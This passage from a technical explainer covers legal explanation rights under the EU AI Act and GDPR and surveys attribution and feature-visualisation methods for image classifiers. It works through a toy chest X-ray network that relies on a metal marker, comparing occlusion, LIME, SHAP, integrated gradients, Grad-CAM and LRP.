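Unlocking a phone with one's face is not on the list either, because Annex III leaves out systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. Providers can also exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, such as one that only performs a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that Article 86 doesn't cover exempted systems, but they don't think a hospital or employer can escape the duty to explain by arguing that it used a high-risk system in a harmless way.

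Diagnostic software such as the X-ray network is generally a medical device, and most of it needs an independent assessment, which makes it high-risk under Annex I. Articles 13 and 14 will then help the radiologist, but they may not apply in full. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already offers equivalent protection, and it can limit these articles for the products concerned. Article 86 would have helped the patient, but it covers only systems listed in Annex III.

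The pneumonia network could still be covered by one entry in Annex III, the one for systems that triage emergency patients. If a manufacturer sells the network for deciding who sees a doctor first, it probably counts. It is less clear whether software counts if it only reorders a radiologist's reading list.

That leaves the GDPR. If a radiologist examines the X-ray, considers the network's score and writes the report, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 doesn't apply and Article 15 doesn't guarantee the patient an explanation of the network's logic. The doctor's involvement has to be genuine, however. Wendehorst and Dorffner cite official guidelines that require the human to have both the training and the authority to depart from the machine's suggestion.

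In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision in its own right, provided that the lender's choice depended decisively on it. It is unclear how far this applies to hospitals. A radiologist who can see the lungs is better placed to question the result than a bank clerk who sees only a number. But if a hospital let the network clear normal X-rays without anyone looking at them, or if its doctors signed whatever the network produced, Article 22 would plausibly apply. Because X-rays are health data, the hospital would then also need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

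So the patient, arguably the person most affected by the X-ray network, gets less from these two laws than someone who is refused a phone contract. The patient can still ask for a copy of the X-ray. They can probably also ask for the network's score, since the Court of Justice held that the right of access extends to the credit profile the agency had made of CK. National rules on what doctors must tell patients also still apply.

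Rules elsewhere also concentrate on decisions that machines make largely alone. The United States has no general federal right to an explanation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whatever technology they use. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations entitle consumers to information about the logic of technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in areas such as lending, employment and healthcare. In February 2026, new provisions under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. They permit more automated decisions, but people must still receive information about significant ones and be able to contest them. In China, Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of automated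 decisions that have a major effect on their rights, and refuse those made by automated means alone.

### What the explanation has to be like

Under the GDPR, the explanation has to be true of the "procedure and principles actually applied". This mattered in CK's case because the agency's account of equally weighted data accompanied a good score, but the operator had received a bad one. The Court held that the agency must explain the difference. In effect, post hoc explanations must be faithful to the model. A heat map that highlights the lungs would fail if the marker had driven the decision, even if the map looked sensible to a doctor. The Court didn't specify how closely an explanation must match the actual procedure, but some simplification must be acceptable because a concise explanation has to leave things out.

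CK could hardly have checked the agency's account herself, and the Court did not grant her the expert's list of comparison scores. Data protection authorities are better placed to check it, because the GDPR empowers them to obtain all the information they need from an organisation. A specialist may therefore test an explanation even if the applicant never does.

The explanation must also be intelligible to the person who receives it. The GDPR calls for plain language and, where appropriate, visualisation, so the explanation can include a picture. Intelligibility depends on the reader. A radiologist who supervises the network under Article 14 of the AI Act can use error rates that would mean little to most patients.

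Finally, the person must be able to use the explanation to contest the decision. An explanation can be true and easy to understand without making this possible. Suppose the hospital told a patient that the top left quarter of the X-ray had counted most. This would be correct for the toy network, but the patient would have nothing to object to until somebody added that the top left quarter contains a metal marker and no sign of disease.

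## Finding which parts of an image a decision depended on

An attribution map shows how much each part of an image counted in a decision. The most direct way to make one is to cover each part in turn and see how far the network's score falls. Anyone who can send images to the network and read its output can do this. Other methods also need the gradient (the rate at which the score changes with each pixel) or the activations inside the network. This extra access usually makes them faster, but not necessarily more faithful.

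### Methods that only need the output

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, a procedure now known as occlusion. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's best guess became "tennis ball". A feature can respond strongly without mattering most to the decision. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in the top layer responded to the lettering, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

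The share of a patch is simply the score of the whole image minus the score without that patch:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without patch } i)$$

In the toy network, hiding the top left quarter removes the metal marker. The score falls from 2 to −1, so this quarter gets 3. Each quarter on the right contains half of the lung opacity and gets 0.5. The bottom left quarter gets 0:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}3&0.5\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

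The marker therefore accounts for three of the four points, or 75%. Measured in probability, the marker contributes 0.61 and the opacity 0.15, so the marker's share would be 80%.

Occlusion takes one run of the network for each position of the patch. Halving the step between positions gives a finer map but quadruples the number of runs.

Hiding one part at a time also fails when two parts of the image carry the same evidence. Suppose another network gives one point if an image contains any markers, and this image contains two. Hiding either marker leaves the score unchanged because the other still earns the point, so the map is blank even though the score depended entirely on the markers. An analyst has to hide several parts at once to notice this.

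LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, hides random combinations:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many variations of the image, each with some superpixels greyed out at random.
3. Run the network on all of them.
4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the network's output from which superpixels are visible.
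5. Highlight the superpixels with the largest weights in the linear model.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z$ is a variation of the image, $z'$ is the list of its visible superpixels, $f$ is the network and $g$ is the linear model. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for variations that resemble the original. LIME also limits the number of superpixels in the explanation (to 10 in an example with Google's Inception network), since nobody can take in hundreds of them. In 2016 one explanation for Inception took around 10 minutes.

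The linear model may fit badly, because a network can be far from linear even for small changes to one image. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the same variations can be used to estimate how well the linear model fits, and that the user could be shown this estimate. Including it with a LIME explanation would be good practice.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, approached the problem through game theory, where Shapley values divide a group's winnings among its players. In their method, SHAP, the players are the parts of the image and the winnings are the output:

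$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all parts, $S$ is a set of parts without part $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are visible. If the parts appear one after another in random order, $\phi_i$ is the average change in the output when part $i$ appears. In the example with two markers, each marker adds one point if it appears before the other and nothing if it appears after. Both orders are equally likely, so each marker gets 0.5, which is much more sensible than the blank map from occlusion. In the toy network, the Shapley values equal the occlusion results because no quarter's contribution depends on what else is visible.

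Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that give each part a share and add the shares up, only this division has all three of these properties. The shares, together with a starting value, add up to the network's output. Parts absent from the input get a share of zero. If the network changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other parts, its share does not fall.

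An exact calculation needs every combination. Four quarters require only 16 images, but 50 superpixels would require more than a quadrillion. Kernel SHAP therefore samples combinations and fits a linear model as LIME does, with different weights. If $M$ is the number of parts and $|z'|$ the number of visible ones, the weight is

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

For an image divided into quarters, this weighting gives 0.25 to each variation with one or three visible quarters and 0.125 to each with two. Nearly empty images therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives the most weight to variations close to the original.

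LIME's highlights can only follow the borders of its superpixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid superpixels by laying random masks over the image. Each mask starts as a coarse grid of visible and hidden cells, which the program enlarges smoothly and shifts by a random number of pixels. Hiding pixels independently would need far more masks, and it might upset the network, since small changes to scattered pixels can alter its output a great deal. The map is an average of the masks, weighted by the network's output for each masked image:

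$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

$M_i(\lambda)$ is 1 where mask $i$ leaves pixel $\lambda$ visible and 0 where it hides the pixel, and $N$ is the number of masks. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that $N$ is usually in the thousands, with one run of the network per mask. In one photograph of a flock of sheep, Petsiuk and colleagues found that the network recognised only the white sheep and mistook a black one for a cow.

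*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that each value in a RISE map is essentially the average prediction when that pixel is visible, not the pixel's contribution, so the maps are easy to misread. Only the differences between values are informative. If each quarter of the toy X-ray is visible half of the time, the average probability is 0.81 with the marker's quarter visible, 0.54 with either opacity quarter visible, and 0.50 with the empty quarter visible. Reading these values as shares would credit the empty quarter with about a fifth of the decision.

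### Methods that use the gradient

Backpropagation, which training uses to adjust the weights, can also keep the weights fixed and work out how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* uses this to replace the network, close to one particular image $I_0$, with a linear function:

$$S_c(I)\approx w^\top I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

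The map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel. For a colour image, it uses the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel. Computing the map is very quick because it takes only one backward pass through the network.

Unlike occlusion, however, the gradient shows where a small change would affect the score most. In the last layer of the toy network, an increase of 1 in any cell of channel B raises the score by 0.75, so the gradient is the same in all four cells and doesn't show where the marker is. Multiplying the gradient by the activation does show this, because the marker's corner gets 0.75 × 4 = 3 and the other three cells of the channel get 0. Samek and colleagues describe the general principle that a feature should get a large share only if it is present in the image and the output is sensitive to it.

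Gradients of deep networks are also noisy. Samek and colleagues fed consecutive frames of a weightlifting video to VGG-16, a common network from 2014, and tracked its score for "barbell". The gradient changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients of many copies of the image, each with small random changes.

Smoothing does not help much with saturation, where more of a feature no longer makes any difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal example, a network with one input and one ReLU:

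$$f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. Here $x$ could represent the amount of lung opacity, with the network certain once $x$ reaches 1. At $x=2$ the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, and so is the gradient times the input. Yet the output depended entirely on the opacity, because without it the output would have been 0 instead of 1.

Their solution, integrated gradients, is to start from a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, often a black image, and to collect the gradients on the way from there to the actual image:

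$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, exactly the change in the output. The shares always add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

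A computer approximates the integral with a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, and they recommend checking that the shares add up. They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions got positive shares and the interiors negative ones, which indicates that the network relied on the boundaries, a detail coarser methods would have missed.

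The argument for integrated gradients starts from axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have. For example, if the image and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, including three further derivations by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn from 2025. But each derivation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so none shows that integrated gradients is the best method without further assumptions.

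Completeness also fixes only the sum of the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, where the inputs are 1 and 3 and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first input, the smaller one. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because neither has any effect without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result, and no obvious experiment would settle the matter.

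### Methods that use the inner layers

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes how the backward pass treats a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at units with an activation of 0. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative signal, so if an active unit lowers the score, its effect disappears from the map. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is no longer a true gradient, but the pictures are much sharper.

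Guided backpropagation produces sharp pictures, but they can look almost the same for different classes. When Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applied it to a photograph of a dog and a cat, the picture for "dog" was nearly identical to the one for "cat". Such a picture may show which patterns the network detected, but it cannot explain why the network preferred one class to the other. Sundararajan and colleagues add that guided backpropagation, like the plain gradient, misses saturated features.

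Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, took advantage of networks that average each channel of the last convolutional layer and then weigh the averages, as the toy network does. The order of these two steps makes no difference to the score. One can therefore weigh the channels first and look at the result before averaging it:

$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c\,f_k(x,y)$$

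This is the class activation map for class $c$, where $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at one position and $w_k^c$ is the channel's weight for the class. For the toy network it is

$$A+3B=\begin{pmatrix}12&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The entries average 4, and subtracting the constant 2 gives the score of 2. The marker's corner holds 12 of the 16 units of positive evidence, or 75%. Dividing each entry by 4 gives the occlusion map. The constant doesn't correspond to any location in the image, and Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.

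The map takes no more computation than an ordinary run of the network, but it requires a network that ends in this way. Zhou and colleagues adapted others, such as AlexNet, by removing their final layers and retraining them, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1–2%. This does not help someone who has to explain decisions that a network has already made, because the retrained network is not the one that made them.

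Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by calculating the weights from gradients. If $F^k$ is channel $k$ of the chosen layer, $Z$ is the number of cells in it, and $y^c$ is the score for the class, then

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k^c F^k\Bigr)$$

In the toy network, the gradient is 1/4 in every cell of channel A and 3/4 in every cell of channel B, so the map is

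$$\tfrac14A+\tfrac34B=\begin{pmatrix}3&0.5\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the class activation map divided by 4. The main text of *Grad-CAM* says that the two methods use equal weights, but the derivation in its appendix leaves a constant factor of $1/Z$. The factor makes no visible difference because software rescales the map for display.

The ReLU at the end removes negative values, which usually come from other objects in the picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, the error rate in locating objects rose from about 60% to 75%. But explaining a decision is a different task from locating an object. A radiologist may well want to know what counted against pneumonia, and leaving the ReLU out would be better for that.

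Averaging the gradients over a channel can also hide important evidence. For example, a bright patch might raise a network's pneumonia score in the upper half of the image and lower it in the lower half. The gradients would then cancel out, giving the channel a weight of about 0, and the map would omit a bright patch even if it decided the case. This can't happen in the toy network because its gradient is the same everywhere in a channel. *GRALIS* (2026) notes more generally that Grad-CAM lacks completeness.

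Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, starts from the score and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. Each unit divides what it receives among the units below it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed. Samek and colleagues give this version of the rule:

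$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{z_{jk}+\gamma\max(0,z_{jk})}{\sum_i\bigl[z_{ik}+\gamma\max(0,z_{ik})\bigr]}\,R_k$$

Here $z_{jk}$ is what unit $j$ in the lower layer contributed to unit $k$ in the upper layer (the activation of $j$ times the weight between them), and $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$. The sum in the denominator covers all contributions to unit $k$, including the bias.

The analyst chooses $\gamma$. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 2 received +3 from one unit below and −1 from another. With $\gamma=0$, the lower units get relevances of 3 and −1. With $\gamma=1$, the positive contribution counts double, and they get 2.4 and −0.4. As $\gamma$ grows, these relevances approach 2 and 0, so a large $\gamma$ hides evidence against the class.

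Samek and colleagues find this rule robust in the lower convolutional layers and use others higher up. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* also combines several rules, including one for the final classification layer and another for the convolutional layers. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP with $\gamma=0$ in every layer gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. Labelling a heat map only "LRP" therefore omits much of the information needed to reproduce it.

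LRP is fast. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues produced 204.1 LRP explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients with 25 evaluations and 2.4 for occlusion with 32×32-pixel patches.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can produce different maps for two networks that give the same output for every possible image, because the networks compute that output differently. The gradients of two such networks are always the same. Someone who wants to know how the decision depends on the image should arguably get the same answer for both networks. But the difference may be what interests someone studying the inner workings of one of them.

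### Choices that change the map

The toy network can't show how much these methods can disagree, because it is linear from the last channels to the score. Samek and colleagues show that occlusion, integrated gradients, basic LRP and Shapley values all give the same result for linear models when the baseline is zero. Real networks are not linear, so the choice of method and its settings matter.

The choice of baseline can change the answer even in the toy network. If the baseline is a blank image, with all activations at 0, integrated gradients gives the marker 3 points and the opacity 1. If the baseline is instead an X-ray of a healthy patient from the same hospital, with a marker in the same corner, the baseline already scores 1 and only one point is left to explain. Integrated gradients gives that point to the opacity, so the marker's share falls from 75% to 0%.

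Both maps are correct. The first explains why the score is higher than for a blank image, and the second explains why it is higher than for a healthy patient at the same hospital. But a hospital that published only the second would hide that its network relies on markers. A patient who wants to contest the result needs to know the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero that conveys a complete absence of signal, and suggest a black image for photographs. On an X-ray, black carries information because air appears black. The formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline, black pixels always get a share of 0. This would be a serious problem for a network that detects collapsed lungs, since the air around a collapsed lung appears dark. A grey or blurred baseline avoids this problem but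 has others. For instance, pixels that match a grey baseline get a share of 0.

Methods that hide parts of the image face the same problem, because something has to fill the gap. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, and according to Grün and colleagues, later researchers used random pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues dim pixels to black to make their maps. They warn that any filling can add false evidence. For example, a network may classify an oval piece of a picture on a plain background as a balloon. Samek and colleagues mention a more elaborate option, which is to fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model. This avoids unnatural edges, but the map then also depends on the generative model, which might fill a gap in an X-ray with more opacity.

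SHAP has a similar problem. In theory, $f(S)$ is the expected output given the visible parts, taken over all plausible contents of the hidden parts. Lundberg and Lee simplify this by treating the parts as independent, so the hidden parts can be filled with content that does not fit the rest of the picture. The training data may not have included any images like these, and the network's output for them may mean very little.

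The size of the patch matters too. A small patch may fail to cover a feature, so the score hardly changes, while a large one may cover several features at once. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35, judging from how the maps looked that it was a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

In LIME, the division into superpixels plays the same role. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of dividing biological images and found that the highlighted areas varied strongly. Quick-Shift, which LIME uses, agreed least with the areas a person had marked as relevant, and Compact-Watershed agreed most. The variation alone is a reason to try more than one division, though agreement with a person does not prove that a map is faithful, since the network may rely on something else.

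The main choice in Grad-CAM is which layer to use. Selvaraju and colleagues got the best-looking maps from the last convolutional layer. Maps from earlier layers, where units respond to smaller and simpler patterns, were worse at locating objects. But the last layer is coarse. If it has seven by seven cells and the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. Software smooths the grid when enlarging it, which makes the map look more precise than it is. Deep networks also have wide receptive fields, so a bright corner in the map does not prove that the evidence was in that corner.

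Finally, the analyst has to choose which number to explain. Samek and colleagues show a picture with a passenger car and a locomotive. Both count in favour of "passenger car" in a map for that class's score, but the locomotive counts against it in a map for the odds of "passenger car" relative to all other classes, because it makes "locomotive" more likely. The analyst doesn't have to make this choice for a network that answers a single yes-or-no question, like the toy network, because its score is already the logarithm of the odds.

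### Location without meaning

Even a perfectly faithful map shows only where the evidence lies, not what the network detected there. Suppose that the radiographer had placed the marker in the bottom right corner of the toy X-ray, on top of the opacity. The score would still be 2, but the class activation map would be

$$A+3B=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&14\end{pmatrix}$$

In the cell that the map highlights, 12 of the 14 units come from the marker. The map would probably still reassure a doctor, because that cell covers a diseased part of the lung. Splitting the map by channel would reveal the marker's contribution, but only to someone who knew what the channels respond to.

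In real images, a highlighted region often contains several features that the network could have used. It may have responded to opacity or a chest drain in a patch of lung, or to an animal's shape or its fur. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a Grad-CAM map can highlight a cat but leave it unclear why the network called it a "tiger cat". They multiply the map by the result of guided backpropagation to bring out details such as stripes. This can suggest an answer, but the viewer still has to guess which visible details mattered.

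Some features have no location. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that classifies sepia-toned pictures as "retro". The tone is everywhere, so no selection of superpixels can explain the decision. The brightness or grain of X-rays from a particular machine would be equally hard to find. A map also doesn't show how features work together. If a network requires both a wheel and a window to recognise a car, the map will highlight both, just as it would if either were enough.

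### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Cost per image | What the values mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Output | One run per patch position | Drop in the score without the patch |
| LIME | Output | Many runs | Weights of a simple model that imitates the network near this image |
| Kernel SHAP | Output | Many runs | Average effect of adding each part |
| RISE | Output | Usually thousands of runs | Average output when the pixel is visible |
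| Plain gradient | Gradient | One backward pass | Effect of a tiny change to the pixel |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Share of the difference from the baseline |
| Guided backpropagation | Access to every ReLU | One backward pass | No clear meaning for a decision |
| Class activation map | Last channels, suitable architecture | One run | Evidence in each cell |
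| Grad-CAM | Channels and gradient | One run and part of a backward pass | Approximate evidence for the class in each cell |
| LRP | Access to every layer | About three runs | Share of the score under the chosen rules |

An outsider such as a regulator, who may only be able to query the network, should probably start with occlusion, because it is easy to carry out and explain. If several parts of the image might carry the same evidence, Kernel SHAP is safer. A developer with full access can get a first impression from Grad-CAM, then cover the highlighted region to see whether the score falls. If the shares assigned to parts of the image have to add up, for example because someone will quote them as percentages, integrated gradients and SHAP are natural choices, provided the explanation names the baseline. For thousands of images, LRP and Grad-CAM are the practical choices.

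Recent studies do not agree on a single best method. *LiteInception* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis in light aircraft, rates integrated gradients as the most rigorous and accurate of four methods but also the most computationally demanding, and describes Grad-CAM as smooth and stable. Its data were not photographs, and the objections to the axioms behind integrated gradients also apply to its claim of rigour. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on malaria diagnosis, warns that Grad-CAM is prone to saturation and noise because it uses the gradient at a single point. The study therefore uses Grad-CAM alongside integrated gradients, SHAP and Score-CAM, which replaces Grad-CAM's gradients with the network's outputs. A region highlighted by methods that work differently is less likely to be an artefact of one of them, though the methods could still share a bad baseline.

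Common settings include a black baseline for integrated gradients and the last convolutional block for Grad-CAM and its relatives, both used in *Playing the network backward* (2026), which compares many methods. These are reasonable starting points for photographs, but the X-ray example shows why nobody should adopt them without thinking. For very large images such as tissue slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* suggests coarser versions of RISE to save time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a reporting checklist. At a minimum, a map should come with the name of the method, the number it explains, the baseline or filling, and the layer, patch size or propagation rules where they apply.

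None of this guarantees that a map is faithful. Checking faithfulness takes separate tests, such as deleting the highlighted pixels or randomising the network's weights. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that maps mostly follow what stands out in an image rather than what is informative for the task. It compares five attribution methods with two baselines that do not use the network, one of them an edge filter. An analyst can easily make the same comparison. If an edge filter produces much the same map as the attribution method, the map may reveal more about the image than about the network.

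## Finding what a single unit responds to

Splitting an attribution map by channel may show that channel 151 contributed most to a decision, but the analyst still has to work out what channel 151 detects. The analyst can collect the images that activate the channel most, or synthesise an image that does. In experiments so far, people have learned at least as much from ordinary photographs as from synthetic images, though the synthetic images are more striking.

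### Collecting the strongest examples

The analyst runs the network on a large set of images, records the unit's activation at every position and keeps the images with the highest values, often nine. Each activation depends only on the pixels in its receptive field, so the analyst can crop each image to that patch. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists the computation as a drawback, though one pass through the images is enough to record the activations of every unit.

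It is harder to tell what the images have in common and which of those shared features the unit responds to. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a lawn mower on grass. The unit might be responding to the mower or to the grass. One way to find out is to occlude parts of the picture and record how much the unit's activation drops.

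The top images also show only the strongest responses. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* describes a channel that responded most to dog faces but also to flowers on a blanket, although none of its top nine images contained flowers. Another channel's top nine images all showed human faces, yet it also responded to the faces of cats and lions. It therefore helps to look at images that activate the unit only moderately.

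The choice of images limits what the analyst can find. If every chest X-ray in the collection has a metal marker, the nine images that most strongly activate a marker-detecting unit may look like an arbitrary selection, particularly if the unit's receptive field is too wide for cropping to isolate the marker.

### Synthesising an image

Erhan and colleagues saw no need to limit the search to existing images. Their method, activation maximisation, looks for the input $x$ with the highest activation $a(x)$ among all inputs of a fixed overall size $\rho$:

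$$x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho}\;a(x)$$

Without a limit on size, one could often raise the activation by making the pixel values more extreme. With that limit, the patch that most activates a first-layer filter is the filter itself, rescaled. For the edge filter with rows −1 0 1, this patch has a dark left column, a neutral middle column and a bright right column. If every pixel must instead lie between 0 and 1, the left column must be 0 and the right column 1, but the middle column can be anything because the filter multiplies it by 0. So even in this simple case, part of the picture comes from the constraint rather than the unit.

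For higher layers there is no such shortcut, and the computer has to approach the solution in steps. It starts from random noise and calculates the gradient for every pixel, as for an attribution map, but for the unit's activation instead of the class score. Then it moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation:

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses this rule. The search can get stuck at an image that no small change improves, even though a different image would activate the unit more. Erhan and colleagues therefore started from nine different noise patterns, and most led to roughly the same picture. But they used handwritten digits and photographic patches of only 12 by 12 pixels. In a network for full photographs, different starting patterns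 give different pictures, especially in the higher layers.

The analyst also has to decide what to maximise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, mostly maximised whole channels. For output classes, they got better pictures by maximising the class's score than by maximising its probability, possibly because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes.

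### Why the plain method produces noise

In a network trained on photographs, plain gradient ascent tends to produce fine, noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't look like anything recognizable. The training images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and the error function does not penalize strong responses to the rest. This explains why such patterns exist, but not why gradient ascent finds them so often.

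There are two tentative explanations. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* reports an experiment in which first-layer filters for coarse edges had an average activation of 90, and those for fine edges only 5.4. To use both kinds of information, the next layer probably needs larger weights for the fine edges. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by these weights, so the search favours fine detail. Olah and colleagues suspect that the cause is filters and pooling windows that move several pixels at a time. For example, a filter of width 3 that moves by 2 covers some pixels once, others twice and others four times, so the gradient reaches the image in a checkerboard pattern.

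The usual answer is regularisation, which means steering the search towards more natural images. In its simplest form, the objective gets a penalty:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\bigl[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\bigr]$$

$R(x)$ is large for images that look unnatural in some specified way, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $R(x)$. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels.

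Blurring the image every few steps has a similar effect, but it removes real edges along with the noise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* combines blurring with three other corrections. One shrinks all pixel values slightly, so that a few extreme pixels can't dominate. The other two set pixels to zero if they are faint or contribute little to the activation, which clears the background. The researchers tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four by looking at the pictures.

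Small random shifts do less damage to edges. Before each step, Olah and colleagues move the image by up to 16 pixels, scale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and move it again by up to 8 pixels. An eye or a wheel still activates the unit after a small shift, whereas a noise pattern that works only in one exact position does little to activate it.

Olah and colleagues also replace the pixels with frequency-space parameters. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones a few pixels long. The computer adjusts the waves instead of the pixels:

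$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w\odot z)$$

Here $z$ holds the adjustable parameters, $w$ gives the broad waves more weight, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. Broad waves also carry most of the energy in natural photographs. This change alters the route of the search but not the activation of any image. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to different pictures.

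Nguyen and colleagues went furthest and used a learned image generator, a second network $G$ that turns a list of numbers $y$ into a realistic picture. The search changes only the list:

$$y^*=\arg\max_y\;\bigl[a(G(y))-\lambda\|y\|\bigr]$$

The pictures look almost like photographs, but the realism may come from the generator rather than the unit. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. They cut the altered classes' images into quarters and shuffled them for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. With the same generator, the pictures for the altered classes came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred, as they should if they reflect what the units learned.

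This is good evidence that the generator does not impose whole objects, natural colours or sharpness. It is weaker evidence about other details, and the pictures got worse for networks whose design differed more from the one used to train the generator. Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was, so a more recognisable picture is not necessarily a better guide to what the unit responds to.

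Olah and colleagues see a trade-off in regularisation. Weak regularisation lets the search find whatever drives the unit, but much of what it finds is noise. Strong regularisation gives natural pictures, which may again include things that merely accompany the cause, like the grass under the lawn mower. *SALVE* (2025) still combines penalties on pixel size and total variation with random transformations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that hand-made regularisation may introduce outside bias, and proposes an alternative called EnergyDPS.

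### What researchers found in image networks

In networks trained on photographs, both procedures show the progression from edges to parts to whole objects that LeCun and colleagues describe. They also show patches of colour in the first layer, and textures between the edges and the parts. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* reports detectors for faces and text in the fourth and fifth layers of a network whose 1,000 classes included neither. Detecting these presumably helped the network recognise other things.

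Synthetic pictures can also show which surroundings a unit responds to. The picture that Nguyen and colleagues generated for "lawn mower" contained grass, which suggests that the unit responds partly to grass. They also followed a unit for "swimming trunks" through training. Its early pictures showed people against a blue ocean, and the garment appeared only after about 300,000 training steps.

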